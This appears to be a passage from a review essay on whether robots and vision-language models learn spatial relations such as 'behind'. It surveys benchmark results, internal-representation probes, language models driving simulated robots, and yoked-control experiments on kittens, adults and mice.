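| Left | withheld | trained | trained |
| Right | withheld | trained | trained |
| Front | withheld | trained | trained |
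| Behind | withheld | trained | trained |

The robot still practised moving the pen to the red block, but the instructions, such as "Place the green pen next to the red block", did not include a direction. By the time of the test it had handled both objects, made the movement and put the pen behind other things, so only the combination of this pair with a direction was new.

A placement counts as correct if the target ends up within 3 inches (7.6 cm) of the reference object and within 45 degrees of the requested direction. If the instruction is to put the pen to the left of the block, a pen 2 inches to the left and 1 inch behind passes, because it is about 27 degrees from directly left. A pen 1.5 inches to the left and 2 inches behind fails, and would count as "behind". Each of the four directions covers a quarter of the circle, so a robot that always put the pen within 3 inches of the block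 but in a random direction would succeed about a quarter of the time.

The researchers tested five models. Two had barely learned the trained pairings, so only the other three completed all 900 trials. For 120 of the scenes with withheld pairings, they also gave the robot a direct instruction. For instance, an instruction to find the crushed can nearest a toy plane and put it in the bowl became "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl". The scene and the required movement stayed the same, but the robot no longer had to work out a spatial description. The table gives success rates over all six tasks.

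| Model | Trained pairings | Withheld pairings | Withheld pairings, 120 scenes | Direct instructions, same 120 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| π0.5 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 67.5% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 81.7% |

The robots could usually carry out the movement, so most of their extra failures came from the spatial instruction. But the drop in success is an average over six tasks, and relational placement contributed little to it.

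| Model | Placement, trained pairings | Placement, withheld pair |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80% | 50% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 72% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 70% | 78% |

Only MolmoAct2 did worse with the withheld pair. For the three models together, placement success fell from 72% to 67%, while success over all six tasks fell from 70% to 46%. Much of the overall drop came from counting, where the models succeeded in 55 to 60% of trials with trained combinations and in none of 150 trials with withheld ones. The experiment shows that robots often fail to recombine what they have learned, but gives only weak evidence that they tie directions to particular objects. Each model had only 20 placement trials with trained pairs, and the researchers did not report "behind" separately from the other directions.

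π0.5 and MolmoAct2 failed to place an object correctly in a withheld pairing 39 times, and in 32 of those failures they went to the right object but produced the wrong arrangement. In the task that required choosing a cup by its state, the robot chose the wrong cup in nearly all the failures.

The researchers also tested trained relations with objects from a different task. Across five tasks, success fell by 9 to 17 percentage points, which suggests that some of what the robots had learned depended on the usual objects. The scenes also differed in other ways, so the new objects may not explain the whole fall. However, although every demonstration with a juggling ball had ended with the ball in the bowl, none of the models put it there by habit when told to place it relative to another object.

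### Stopping because the objects are close

Another test in *Spa-Bench* started with the target near the reference object. In half the trials, the target was already in the requested position, so the robot only had to stay still. In the other half, the robot had to move the target. Each model had 20 trials of each kind.

| Model | Relation already held | Robot had to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95% | 5% |
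| π0.5 | 80% | 15% |
| MolmoAct2 | 75% | 5% |

A robot that had checked the direction would have done well in both columns. The researchers conclude that the models tended to stay still whenever the two objects were close together. If the test had included only the first column's trials, the models would have seemed able to recognise a relation.

The demonstrations may explain this habit. If the pen was close to the block only at the end of a demonstration, a model could learn to stop when the two were close, without comparing directions. Demonstrations that began with the pen close to the block but on the wrong side would break the link between closeness and stopping, because the person would still have to move the pen.

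The same models could often put an object on the correct side in the main test. They used their knowledge of direction to decide where to put things, but not whether they needed to act. In PixelWorld's terms, they had partly learned to bring a relation about but had learned little about checking whether it held.

### The same goal in other words

"The cube is behind the bowl" and "the bowl is in front of the cube" describe the same arrangement when both use the robot's frame. A robot that understands the relation should respond to both in the same way. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj et al., 2026) tested this with three world-action models, which resemble vision-language-action models but also predict what the cameras will see as the robot moves.

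The experiment covered 12 goals across four simulated tabletop scenes, with each goal worded in three ways. For "cube behind the bowl", the direct instruction was "Put the rubiks cube behind the bowl". The target-first version asked the robot to place the cube so that the cube was behind the bowl, and the reference-first version asked it to place the cube "so that the bowl is in front of the Rubik's cube". In all three, the cube is the object to move. Testing three models on each wording, with eight starting arrangements per goal, made 864 runs.

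A run succeeded if the requested relation held for one full second while the target rested on its support, almost motionless and clear of the gripper. On average, the success rate was 12.2 percentage points higher with target-first than with reference-first wording (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 15.4 points). The gap was much larger for some goals. For example, the robots got a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box in 20 of 24 target-first runs but only 2 of 24 reference-first runs.

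For "behind", the average gap was reversed. The table shows how many of the eight runs succeeded.

| Model | Direct | Target-first | Reference-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Across all three wordings, the robots got the cube behind the bowl in 11 of 72 runs, in front of it in 3 of 72, and to its left in 24 of 72. The scene and objects were the same, so the difference suggests that depth relations were harder for these models than left and right. The evidence is limited because all these runs began from the same eight starting arrangements.

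Abbas and colleagues then tested whether the language part of each model could interpret the instructions correctly, without moving the robot. It had to identify the object to move, the reference object and the final relation between them. Given only text, FLUX's language part got all ten target-first instructions right but only four of the ten reference-first ones. In all six errors, it reversed the relation, for example by taking "right" as "left".

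Nano's language part interpreted every instruction correctly from text alone. Adding camera images and descriptions of the viewpoints led it to reverse the relation eight times, including three times on "cube behind the bowl". But misreading can't explain all of Nano's failures with the cube, because it interpreted the direct and target-first instructions correctly under every condition and still never got the cube behind the bowl with either.

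*Spa-Bench* also tested the effect of wording. Rephrasing the spatial instructions lowered success by 7 to 15 percentage points for all three models, while rephrasing the direct instructions lowered it for only one. The models therefore seem to depend more on exact wording when the instruction describes a spatial relation.

### Goals met by accident, and goals undone

Nano's seven recorded successes with "behind" may be a very poor measure of how often it obeyed the instruction. In one of them, which Abbas and colleagues examined on video, the robot left the cube where it was and moved the bowl forward, which put the cube behind the bowl. The scoring program recorded a success because it checked only that the gripper was clear of the cube, and the robot was still holding the bowl. The researchers picked this run before watching the video, because its recorded outcome differed from that of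 the matching target-first run, and they don't say how many of the other six were like it.

This scoring mistake is easy to make with relations because a relation depends on two objects, and moving either one can make it true. A test of lifting a cup doesn't have this problem. A scoring program could avoid the mistake by recording which object moved.

The scores also depend on when the program checks the arrangement. Each run lasted 20 to 40 seconds, and the robot kept moving even after it had succeeded. The requested arrangement held at some point in 43.2% of runs but at the end in only 21.8%, with the four scenes weighted equally.

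The first figure is partly due to goals that were already met at the start. For three of the 12 goals, the objects began in the requested arrangement, so all 216 runs counted as successes at some point, whatever the robot did. The arrangement held at the end in only 97 of them. For the other nine goals, which required a change, the robots achieved the requested arrangement at some point in 167 of 648 runs (26%) and had it at the end in 94 (15%).

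Xu and colleagues saw a similar fault in their drawing robots. Some models completed an object and then kept drawing over it. A person could switch the robot off at the right moment, but a robot working alone would have to recognise that it had finished.

### Crowded scenes and hidden objects

In the tests described so far, the robot could usually see the objects it needed. In real rooms, an object behind others may be partly or wholly hidden. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models and one world-action model in simulated homes where other objects crowded around the target, covered it or enclosed it. The robot had to pick up the target, and the instructions did not use the word "behind".

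| Where the target was | Scenes | Success across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Among objects that partly hid it | 1,000 | 3 to 18% |
| Beneath other objects | 1,000 | 3 to 14% |
| Inside a closed container, such as a drawer | 500 | 0% |

All the scenes were solvable, since the researchers kept only those in which a planning program with full access to the simulation had succeeded. The models succeeded less than half as often when five or more objects stood near a partly hidden target as when none did. In crowded scenes, they failed mainly because the robot went for the wrong object, which suggests a misreading of the scene rather than clumsy movement.

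The low scores are probably not an artefact of the simulation. Guru and colleagues compared the simulated results for partly hidden objects with 295 trials on real robots, and the five models ranked in the same order in both.

Another task tested whether a robot could remember where something was. The robot saw a ball under one of two raised mugs, then the mugs dropped and hid it, and the robot had to lift the correct one. None of the models succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. They choose movements from the current images, which no longer show where the ball is once the mugs have dropped. A robot using one of these models would have the same problem if it were told to fetch a cup after losing sight of it behind a box.

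Guru and colleagues suspect that the shared training data limits these models more than their designs do. All five had trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings of one type of robot arm. In a sample of 396 recordings, only 69 had four or more objects close to the target, and instructions almost never mentioned something hidden. The models also tended to succeed in the same scenes. In 38 of the 1,000 scenes with partly hidden targets, the same three models all succeeded, whereas we would expect about 5.5 such scenes if their successes were unrelated.

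This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because some scenes are easier than others for any robot, which would also make the successes coincide. A better test would train the same model with and without crowded scenes.

### Reaching the right place and still failing

A robot can correctly identify where an object should go and still drop it on the way. The direct instructions in *Spa-Bench* removed the spatial problem, but the robots still failed in 11 to 18% of trials, which is a rough measure of how often they fail in carrying out the task.

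For the mug task, Guru and colleagues built a robot system that chose one of the two mugs at random and tried to lift it. It succeeded 17% of the time. A random choice is right half the time, so the system probably lifted about 35% of the mugs it tried. When the researchers replaced the random choice with a model that could remember where the ball was, success rose to 28%, which suggests that the model chose the right mug about four times out of five. Most of the remaining failures were therefore failures to lift the mug.

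Small disturbances can also disrupt a movement. Xiao and colleagues changed the arm's starting position and added errors to its movements in their *VLA-GAUGE* scenes. They scored each model on a scale where 100 means it did as well as without the disturbance. The average was 16.5, and only two of the 12 models scored above 18. An early error changes what the camera sees next, so the model can drift further from the situations in its demonstrations. A robot whose arm starts somewhere new may fail to put a cup behind a box even if it has correctly worked out where the cup should go.

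### More varied training

Moving the objects around in the training data can keep a robot from learning places instead of relations. Xiao and colleagues tried this with π0.5.

1. They collected 27 scenes in which all 12 models had failed every time, and set 6 of them aside for the final test.
2. For each of the four spatial scenes left for training, they made eight variants by moving either the target or the reference object between 1 and 5 cm to the left, to the right, towards the robot or away from it. They changed the instruction where necessary.
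3. They added variants for the other five abilities, such as reworded instructions and longer sequences of actions.
4. People steered the robot through 50 successful demonstrations of each scene, and the researchers trained π0.5 further on these.

On the held-out test scenes, success rose by 72.4 percentage points overall and by 83.0 points on spatial reasoning. This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but it rests on only six test scenes for six abilities, an average of one each. The researchers had chosen those scenes because every model had failed there, which left a lot of room to improve. They also added all the kinds of new data together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the spatial gain came from moving the objects. It does show that π0.5 could learn to handle such scenes once it had suitable demonstrations, which counts against the idea that its design makes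 them impossible.

The drawing experiments of Xu and colleagues gave similar results. π0 and π0.5 generally drew better when they trained on more kinds of object or more demonstrations of each, although a third model did not improve consistently. But when Xu and colleagues added "over" and "under" to training that had covered only left and right, the models drew the objects themselves less well, even when they arranged them correctly. Training on more relations may therefore require more data to keep the other skills at the same level.

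### Supplying the positions

A different remedy is to give the robot the information it seems to lack, without changing its training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, attribute the failures to visual shortcuts. They argue that a model trained on too few kinds of scene links its movements to irrelevant features of the picture, and so can't recombine objects and destinations it already knows.

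The method adds a separate program that finds the objects named in the instruction and estimates their positions. It then guides the robot's hand to a position, relative to the right object, that resembles one in the demonstrations. The original model takes over from there without further training. This raised success rates on new combinations by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and up to 75.0 on a real robot, without harming performance on standard tasks.

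These figures are best cases, not averages, but gains of that size would be hard to explain if the robots lacked the necessary movements. The result fits *Spa-Bench*, where directly naming the target in the instruction was enough to recover most of the lost success. However, a separate program finds the objects, as in Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' tabletop system, so the robot itself has not learned to connect the words with the scene.

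### Adding the third dimension

Most of these models receive only flat images, but "behind" depends on depth, so researchers have tried adding information about three-dimensional shape. *PointACT* (2026) gives the robot a point cloud, a set of measured positions on the surfaces around it. Feeding these points directly into the part of the model that generates movements consistently improved performance.

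Park and colleagues trained part of their model's vision system to imitate another network that recovers three-dimensional structure from ordinary pictures. This lets the robot benefit from that structure with cameras alone, without the extra sensor. In one comparison on LIBERO, adding this training step raised average success from 58.7% to 94.1%, and from 62.4% to 95.8% on the spatial tasks. But a high LIBERO score doesn't guarantee success in new arrangements, as the results for OpenVLA-OFT, Evo-1 and NORA show.

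The researchers also compared versions with and without this training on a real robot. Each had to pick up an object, either one from training or one of five new ones, and put it in a sink. The version with the training succeeded in 18 of 30 trials and the other in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In many of its failures, the version without the training went to the correct object but closed the gripper too early or too late. Park and colleagues conclude that three-dimensional information mainly helps the robot judge distance and time its grasp after it has identified the target. This evidence suggests that the information corrects errors in movement more than errors in understanding the instruction. The robot might need both kinds of correction to put a cup behind a box, but none of the study's real-robot tasks involved placing one object behind another.

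## How well do models that only look and read understand "behind"?

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures without moving anything, so it can't fail by dropping a cup, as a robot can. Such a model is passive if it learned only from text, images and video that it had no part in producing. If a passive model could reliably handle "behind" with unfamiliar objects and layouts, acting would not be necessary for learning it. Failure wouldn't show that acting is necessary, because the model might have needed only more or better pictures.

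### Is "behind" harder than "left of"?

Left and right in the viewer's frame match left and right in the picture. But a picture has no third dimension, so a model has to infer which of two objects is farther away. We therefore expect "behind" to be harder than "left" or "right", and four tests allow a comparison.

*SpatialChain* (2026) reports accuracy on each relation separately for models including Anthropic's Claude 4.6. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests a small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on photographs such as one of a cup in front of a spoon. It counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it with the options in either order, so guessing would score 25%. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 1,400 four-option questions about cluttered photographs. *Can Text-to-Image Models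 Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) tests image generators, which have to draw an arrangement from a description.

| Study | Model | Depth | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpatialChain* | Claude 4.6 | 93% on "in front of", 100% on "behind" | 76% on "left of", 83% on "right of" |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | 73% on "in front of" and "behind" | 82% on left and right |
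| Wasi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 55% on depth and occlusion | 63% on relative positioning |
| *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* | Image generators | 63 to 64.5% on front and back | 63 to 64.5% on left and right |

Claude 4.6's perfect score on "behind" comes from only three questions, compared with more than 300 each for "left of" and "right of". Its score on "in front of" may also overstate its understanding, because a model can often guess this relation from which words usually occur together. For example, people usually sit in front of televisions, so a model could answer correctly without using the picture.

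Wasi and colleagues' results fit the expectation better. All seven commercial models they tested scored 3 to 12 percentage points lower on depth and occlusion than on relative positioning. However, most of these models date from 2025, and each category mixes several kinds of question. The image generators did equally well on all four directions from the camera's viewpoint, and worse on all four when the description used the reference object's own directions.

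High scores on "above" can also mislead. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes an earlier test of 14 models, with blank images as a control. Every capable model relied on the picture for left and right, but for above and below they relied largely on what is usual, such as lamps hanging above tables. For depth, the models' internal states contained the order of the objects, but the models used it in reverse. In another experiment, randomly shuffling the pieces of the picture inside the model LLaVA-1.5 barely changed its score on CV-Bench, a standard test.

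### When the farther object is lower in the picture

In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on the shortcut of treating the higher object in a picture as the farther one. They used questions about which object is closer to or farther from the camera. The questions don't use the word "behind", but CLEVR defines it by the same comparison.

The researchers sorted the questions in existing tests by whether the farther object was higher or lower in the picture. In one test, EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object was higher in 81% of the questions about distance and lower in 11%. In the rest, the two objects were at nearly the same height. The table shows accuracy on the first two groups.

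| Model | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% |
| Same, after 2 million spatial training examples | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% |
| Same, after 2 million spatial training examples | 60.7% | 41.1% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% |

Every model did much worse when the farther object was lower in the image. Extra training helped NVILA with these cases but made Qwen2.5-VL-3B worse at them, even though Qwen's overall score on EmbSpatial-Bench rose from 62.3% to 65.7%. A model can therefore score higher on a test made up mostly of ordinary photographs by relying more on height in the image.

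Photographs also contain other clues to distance, such as size and overlap, so Min and colleagues built a simulated corridor called SpatialTunnel. Objects can be placed on its floor, walls or ceiling, and on the ceiling the farther object appears lower. They kept two objects at fixed distances and moved each through 16 positions around the corridor, giving 256 arrangements with the same correct answer.

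They scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 0.95 and 0.88. This shows that a model that only answers questions about pictures can largely avoid the height shortcut, which is evidence against the necessity claim. But Qwen3-VL-235B still dropped by more than 30 points on the photographs in EmbSpatial-Bench, so its success in the corridor doesn't guarantee success in cluttered rooms. GPT-5.5 showed a similar weakness in Dan's test.

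### Directions inside a model

Min and colleagues also examined how the models represent these relations. At each stage of processing, a neural network turns the picture and the question into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers asked each question twice, the second time with the two objects swapped, and subtracted the first list from the second:

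δ = h₂ − h₁

Because the picture stays the same, most of what doesn't concern the relation cancels out. The difference δ is an arrow that points, for example, from "left" to "right". If a model represents left and right consistently, these arrows should point the same way for every pair of objects. This consistency was measured as the average cosine similarity between the arrows, after reversing those for the opposite relation. The average is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and about 0 if they have no common direction.

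For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average consistency was 0.37 for left and right, 0.29 for above and below, and 0.04 for near and far. Distance was the least consistent of the three in every model for which Min and colleagues list these values. Even RoboRefer, trained on more than 20 million examples that included depth images, reached only 0.18 for distance, compared with 0.83 for above and below.

A second measure tests whether a model confuses "far" with "above":

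E = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

Each term compares the average arrows for two relations. E is 1 if "above" points exactly the same way as "far" and "below" exactly the same way as "close", and 0 if height and distance are independent. NVILA-Lite-2B scored 0.54, and RoboRefer, which builds on the same model, scored 0.36. If opposite relations had exactly opposite arrows, these scores would put "above" and "far" about 57 and 69 degrees apart, respectively, compared with 90 degrees for independent directions.

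Models with more consistent arrows for distance in the corridor also did better on photographs in which the farther object was lower (correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 on two tests). These correlations are across models, so they don't show that making one model's arrows more consistent would correct its answers.

### How models keep track of which object is where

Cui and colleagues went further by altering a model's internal states and seeing how its answers changed. A vision-language model has two main parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A language model then processes these lists together with the words of the question.

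The main experiments used pictures of three coloured squares in a row and questions such as "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?"

1. The researchers ran Qwen2-VL-7B on two pictures with different colours and different questions, and copied its internal state at the last word from one run into the other. At layers 20 to 22, this made the model name the colour of the square in the position that had been correct in the other picture. At that stage the model was carrying something like "third object", and it looked up the colour afterwards.
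2. They swapped the patches that contained the left and right squares. This didn't reliably change the answer. When they also swapped the strips of background above and below the squares, the answer switched. The encoder had spread information about position into the empty background.
3. They removed the information about position from the encoder's output. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing, because the language model partly rebuilt the order of the squares.

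In most of the models tested, the encoder was the main source of position information and the language model was a backup. Pixtral-12B was an exception, since its language model appeared to work out the order by itself. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) also found position information in the encoders of models that score how well a picture matches a sentence. It located the parts of the picture that matched each object's name and compared their average positions. Without further training, this scored an average of 0.87 out of 1 for left and right and 0.84 for above and below.

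These experiments deal with positions on a flat picture, where no square is in front of another. For "in front of" and "behind", Cui and colleagues tested only a correction. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two positions apart from the encoder's output, then added a multiple of the classifier's learned direction to every patch. This corrected Qwen2-VL-2B's answers for 76% of the images it had got wrong, while adding a random direction corrected 27%. The result suggests that the encoder had captured which object was in front, but too weakly for the language model to use.

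The percentages overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers retested only the failures and assumed that the other answers would stay correct. If most of the failures had the same correct answer, pushing the model towards that word would also have fixed them. Cui and colleagues mention this problem in their test of "on" and "under" with another model, where "on" was the correct answer for 53 of the 55 failures. The added direction might also represent height in the picture instead of depth. The researchers leave a causal account of "in front of" and "behind" to later work.

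Cui and colleagues found that a direction learned from left and right corrected 33% of errors about above and below, almost as many as a direction learned from above and below (35%). They suggest that the model uses a shared code for "first" and "second". The same code might also work for depth if the encoder could supply the right order.

### Predicting the result of a change

If concepts consist in knowing how sensations change when one acts, models that only look and read should do especially badly at predicting the effects of an action. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,862 questions about 182 real indoor scenes. A model sees photographs of a room, reads about a change, and answers a question about the result without seeing it.

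Suppose a chair is two metres from the camera and a ball is three metres away in the same direction. If someone moves the ball 1.5 metres towards the camera, it will be in front of the chair. The direction questions use eight horizontal directions, so they include cases like this one. Other questions ask about distance, which objects hide others, and which objects would move along with another.

The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 58.0% of questions correctly, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 38.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 67.1% on unchanged rooms, 45.3% when one object had moved or disappeared, and 69.4% when the whole room turned around the camera, so it predicted some changes better than others.

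The type of change may explain the difference. If the whole room makes a half turn while the camera stays put, a ball that was behind a chair is now in front of it. A model can find the new direction by reversing the old one, without knowing any distances. When only the ball moves, the answer depends on how far it moved and how far it was from the chair.

Li and colleagues describe two types of failure in their example cases. In the first, the model misjudges the original scene. It may get the depth order wrong, rely on positions in the picture or fail to combine views from different photographs. In the second, it locates the objects correctly but misjudges the effect of a change to the scene. When a question involved moving a table with a computer mouse on it, for example, models didn't move the mouse with the table. When a question involved removing a tap in front of a soap bottle, they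 concluded that the whole bottle would be visible, although something else would still hide part of it.

Li and colleagues then gave the models a written description of the room's three-dimensional layout along with the photographs. This raised accuracy by 30.7 percentage points for commercial models and 10.9 points for open ones. Much of the commercial models' difficulty was therefore in recovering the layout from photographs, since they could work out many of the changes once they had it. Generated pictures of the outcome helped much less, partly because the image generators often distorted or omitted objects.

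Training on more examples also helped, although the model never acted. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 12,249 questions about 54 other scenes, and its overall accuracy rose from 34.0% to 65.7%. Its accuracy on directions from the camera's viewpoint in unchanged rooms rose from 49.2% to 88.6%. This is evidence against the claim that acting is necessary, because the model learned to judge such relations in unfamiliar rooms from labelled photographs. But the same program generated the training and test questions, and average accuracy on six other tests of spatial reasoning rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%.

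### What can text alone teach?

The gain from written layouts shows that much of the reasoning about "behind" doesn't require a picture. Dan's test, which supplied coordinates and a definition of each relation, showed the same thing.

All the models in these experiments had also trained on pictures, so the results don't show that they learned the rule from text alone. To test that, researchers would have to give a model trained only on text the coordinates of a viewer and some objects in an unfamiliar arrangement. A model that passed would understand the geometry of "behind" but would need another program to extract the coordinates from a photograph. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model, having no senses, would know what "behind" means.

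Models also learn from text which arrangements are common, so they can answer correctly without using the picture. A model that has read many sentences about people in front of televisions will probably say "in front of" even when the picture shows a person behind one. The blank images used with the 14 models help detect this problem, and pictures of unusual arrangements would too.

### Language models that control robots

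Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several general-purpose language models by having them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model first practised in five scenes and kept the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

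GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model always walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Loading a dishwasher was much harder, and only five dishes ended up in the rack across the models' 90 combined attempts. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

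General-purpose models also do well against systems built for robots. In November 2026, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second in its robot control index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It improved at finding a marker pen hidden by other objects and at pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach. The towel task resembles the tray-pulling that Fichtl and colleagues' simulated arm learned from thousands of examples.

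These results depend partly on the software that connects the model to the robot. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can set the positions of a robot's gripper directly. However, it pauses for seconds at a time between movements, which is too slow for most robot tasks.

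A simulated comparison suggests that spatial understanding is one of these models' strengths. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general-purpose models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but lost to one of the robot models at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Without feedback on how far a movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

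### Are these models still passive?

GPT-6.2 Astra is an agent when it controls a robot, but it is harder to say whether it learned about space passively. Much of its training material is text and images that people produced. But developers also train such models by trial and error on tasks such as writing code and using software, where the model's actions determine what it receives next. Companies don't publish everything they train on, so the material may also include recordings of robots.

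Some of this experience may teach a model about space. Williams describes GPT-6 Astra building three-dimensional computer models of a house and a car's transmission. A system that turns such an object on the screen, looks at the result and corrects it can learn how the parts move relative to one another, as a person does by walking round a chair.

The humanoid test added some physical practice, though only in simulation. A model's only memory of the five practice scenes was its notes and code. If it wrote down that the robot's hand tended to stop short of the shelf, it had learned this by acting, even though nobody had retrained its network.

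This makes it less plausible that a system must handle physical objects for a long time before it can deal with them. Some kind of acting could still be necessary, since these models have acted on computers and, during practice, through the simulated robot. Their success also provides little evidence about whether they understand "behind". The humanoid carried boxes to shelves and watered plants, but none of its manipulation tasks required it to put one object behind another.

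## Does acting teach more than watching?

GPT-6.2 Astra can control robots well, but that doesn't show whether acting taught it anything about space. Finding out would require comparing it with a similar learner that had only watched. Experimenters have made such comparisons with kittens, children and smaller neural networks, but the results are hard to combine because an agent that acts can differ from one that watches in several ways.

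The agent may act during training, so that its choices affect what it learns. It may also act during the test, for example by walking round a chair before saying what is behind it, which can raise its score without teaching it anything. An agent that moves also usually receives more varied pictures than one that only watches, which may get a single photograph of each scene. More varied pictures would probably help a learner that never moved, too.

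### The yoked control

Psychologists use a yoked control to test whether choosing actions helps a learner beyond what it observes. They pair a learner that acts with one that receives the same observations without choosing them. If a robot walks round a chair until a ball comes into view, its partner sees the ball come into view too. Any advantage the acting robot has can't come from having seen more.

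The partner may still lack information. If it receives only the pictures, it doesn't know which changes came from movement, a distinction Poincaré thought essential. If it also receives a record of every movement, it lacks only the ability to choose the movements.

With computers this control can be too exact, because two identical networks trained in the same way on the same experience end up identical, even if only one of them chose the actions. A useful experiment therefore needs learners that start out different. If the one that acts still learns more, the likely reason is that its experience was suited to correcting its own mistakes. For example, a learner that confuses "behind" with "higher in the picture" needs a viewpoint where the object behind is not the higher one, while its partner may need to see something else.

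### Kittens on a carousel

In the best-known yoked experiment, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them, in ten pairs, into a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanism moved the other along with it so that both saw much the same things. The kittens spent three hours a day there for eight weeks, according to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020), a review of this work and the reactions to it.

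Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the riders showed no sign of doing so. The riders also failed tests of placing their paws by sight and of blinking. Held proposed that an animal learns how its own movements change what it senses. When a kitten rides, the scene changes without any matching command to its legs. O'Regan and Noë's later theory of seeing resembles this explanation.

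Held's group tested whether riding had made the kittens reluctant to respond to what they saw. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the tests with the eye they had used for walking and failed with the other, whereas a general reluctance would have affected both eyes. But the kittens may have paid less attention while riding, which would have affected only the eye they used then.

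Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause, so they gave kittens that could not walk something to attend to. Some watched toy cars race round a track, and others could drive their own cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. These kittens could tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch could not. This is good evidence that kittens can learn to see depth without walking.

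Walk's result doesn't show that a kitten can learn without moving at all. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that Walk's kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how their own movements changed what they saw. The researchers also mention another interpretation of the original result, that the riders saw depth normally but had not yet learned to connect it with their leg movements. A kitten can respond to the cliff test only by moving, so the test can't distinguish failing to recognise depth from failing to act on it.

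### Yoking adults and mice

Held also studied adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for the shift if they moved their own hand, but not if an experimenter moved it for them. They also adjusted after walking about, but not after being pushed in a wheelchair. People who steered the wheelchair themselves didn't adjust either, which suggests that choosing one's route is not enough and that the learner has to practise the movement that needs correcting.

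Several later experiments found no difference between moving and being moved, and some found that people adjusted without any movement. By the time Held left the subject in the 1970s, most researchers had concluded that moving oneself helps but is not essential. Bermejo and colleagues find that this debate, too, includes claims that one's own movement helps perceptual learning, that it is necessary, and that it is part of what perceptual learning is. They add that "active" and "passive" are matters of degree, since a person can start a movement without controlling it, or monitor one that somebody else controls.

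Experiments suggest that moving while looking affects how people see depth. In studies that Bermejo and colleagues describe, people looked at moving patterns that fit more than one three-dimensional arrangement. What they saw depended on whether they had moved their own heads or an experimenter had moved them, even when the pattern reaching the eye was the same. But these studies tested adults interpreting an ambiguous scene, so they provide little evidence about how people first learn to see depth.

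A more recent experiment yoked mice in virtual reality. Researchers fixed each mouse's head in front of a screen and stood the mouse on a large ball. When one mouse walked, its partner's ball and screen moved in the same way. Brain recordings suggested that vision develops normally only when a mouse's movements control what it sees. However, Froese and Ortiz-Garin note that the partner could try to walk one way while its ball rolled another, so its experience was scrambled as well as unchosen. The same problem can arise with any living partner that keeps trying to move.

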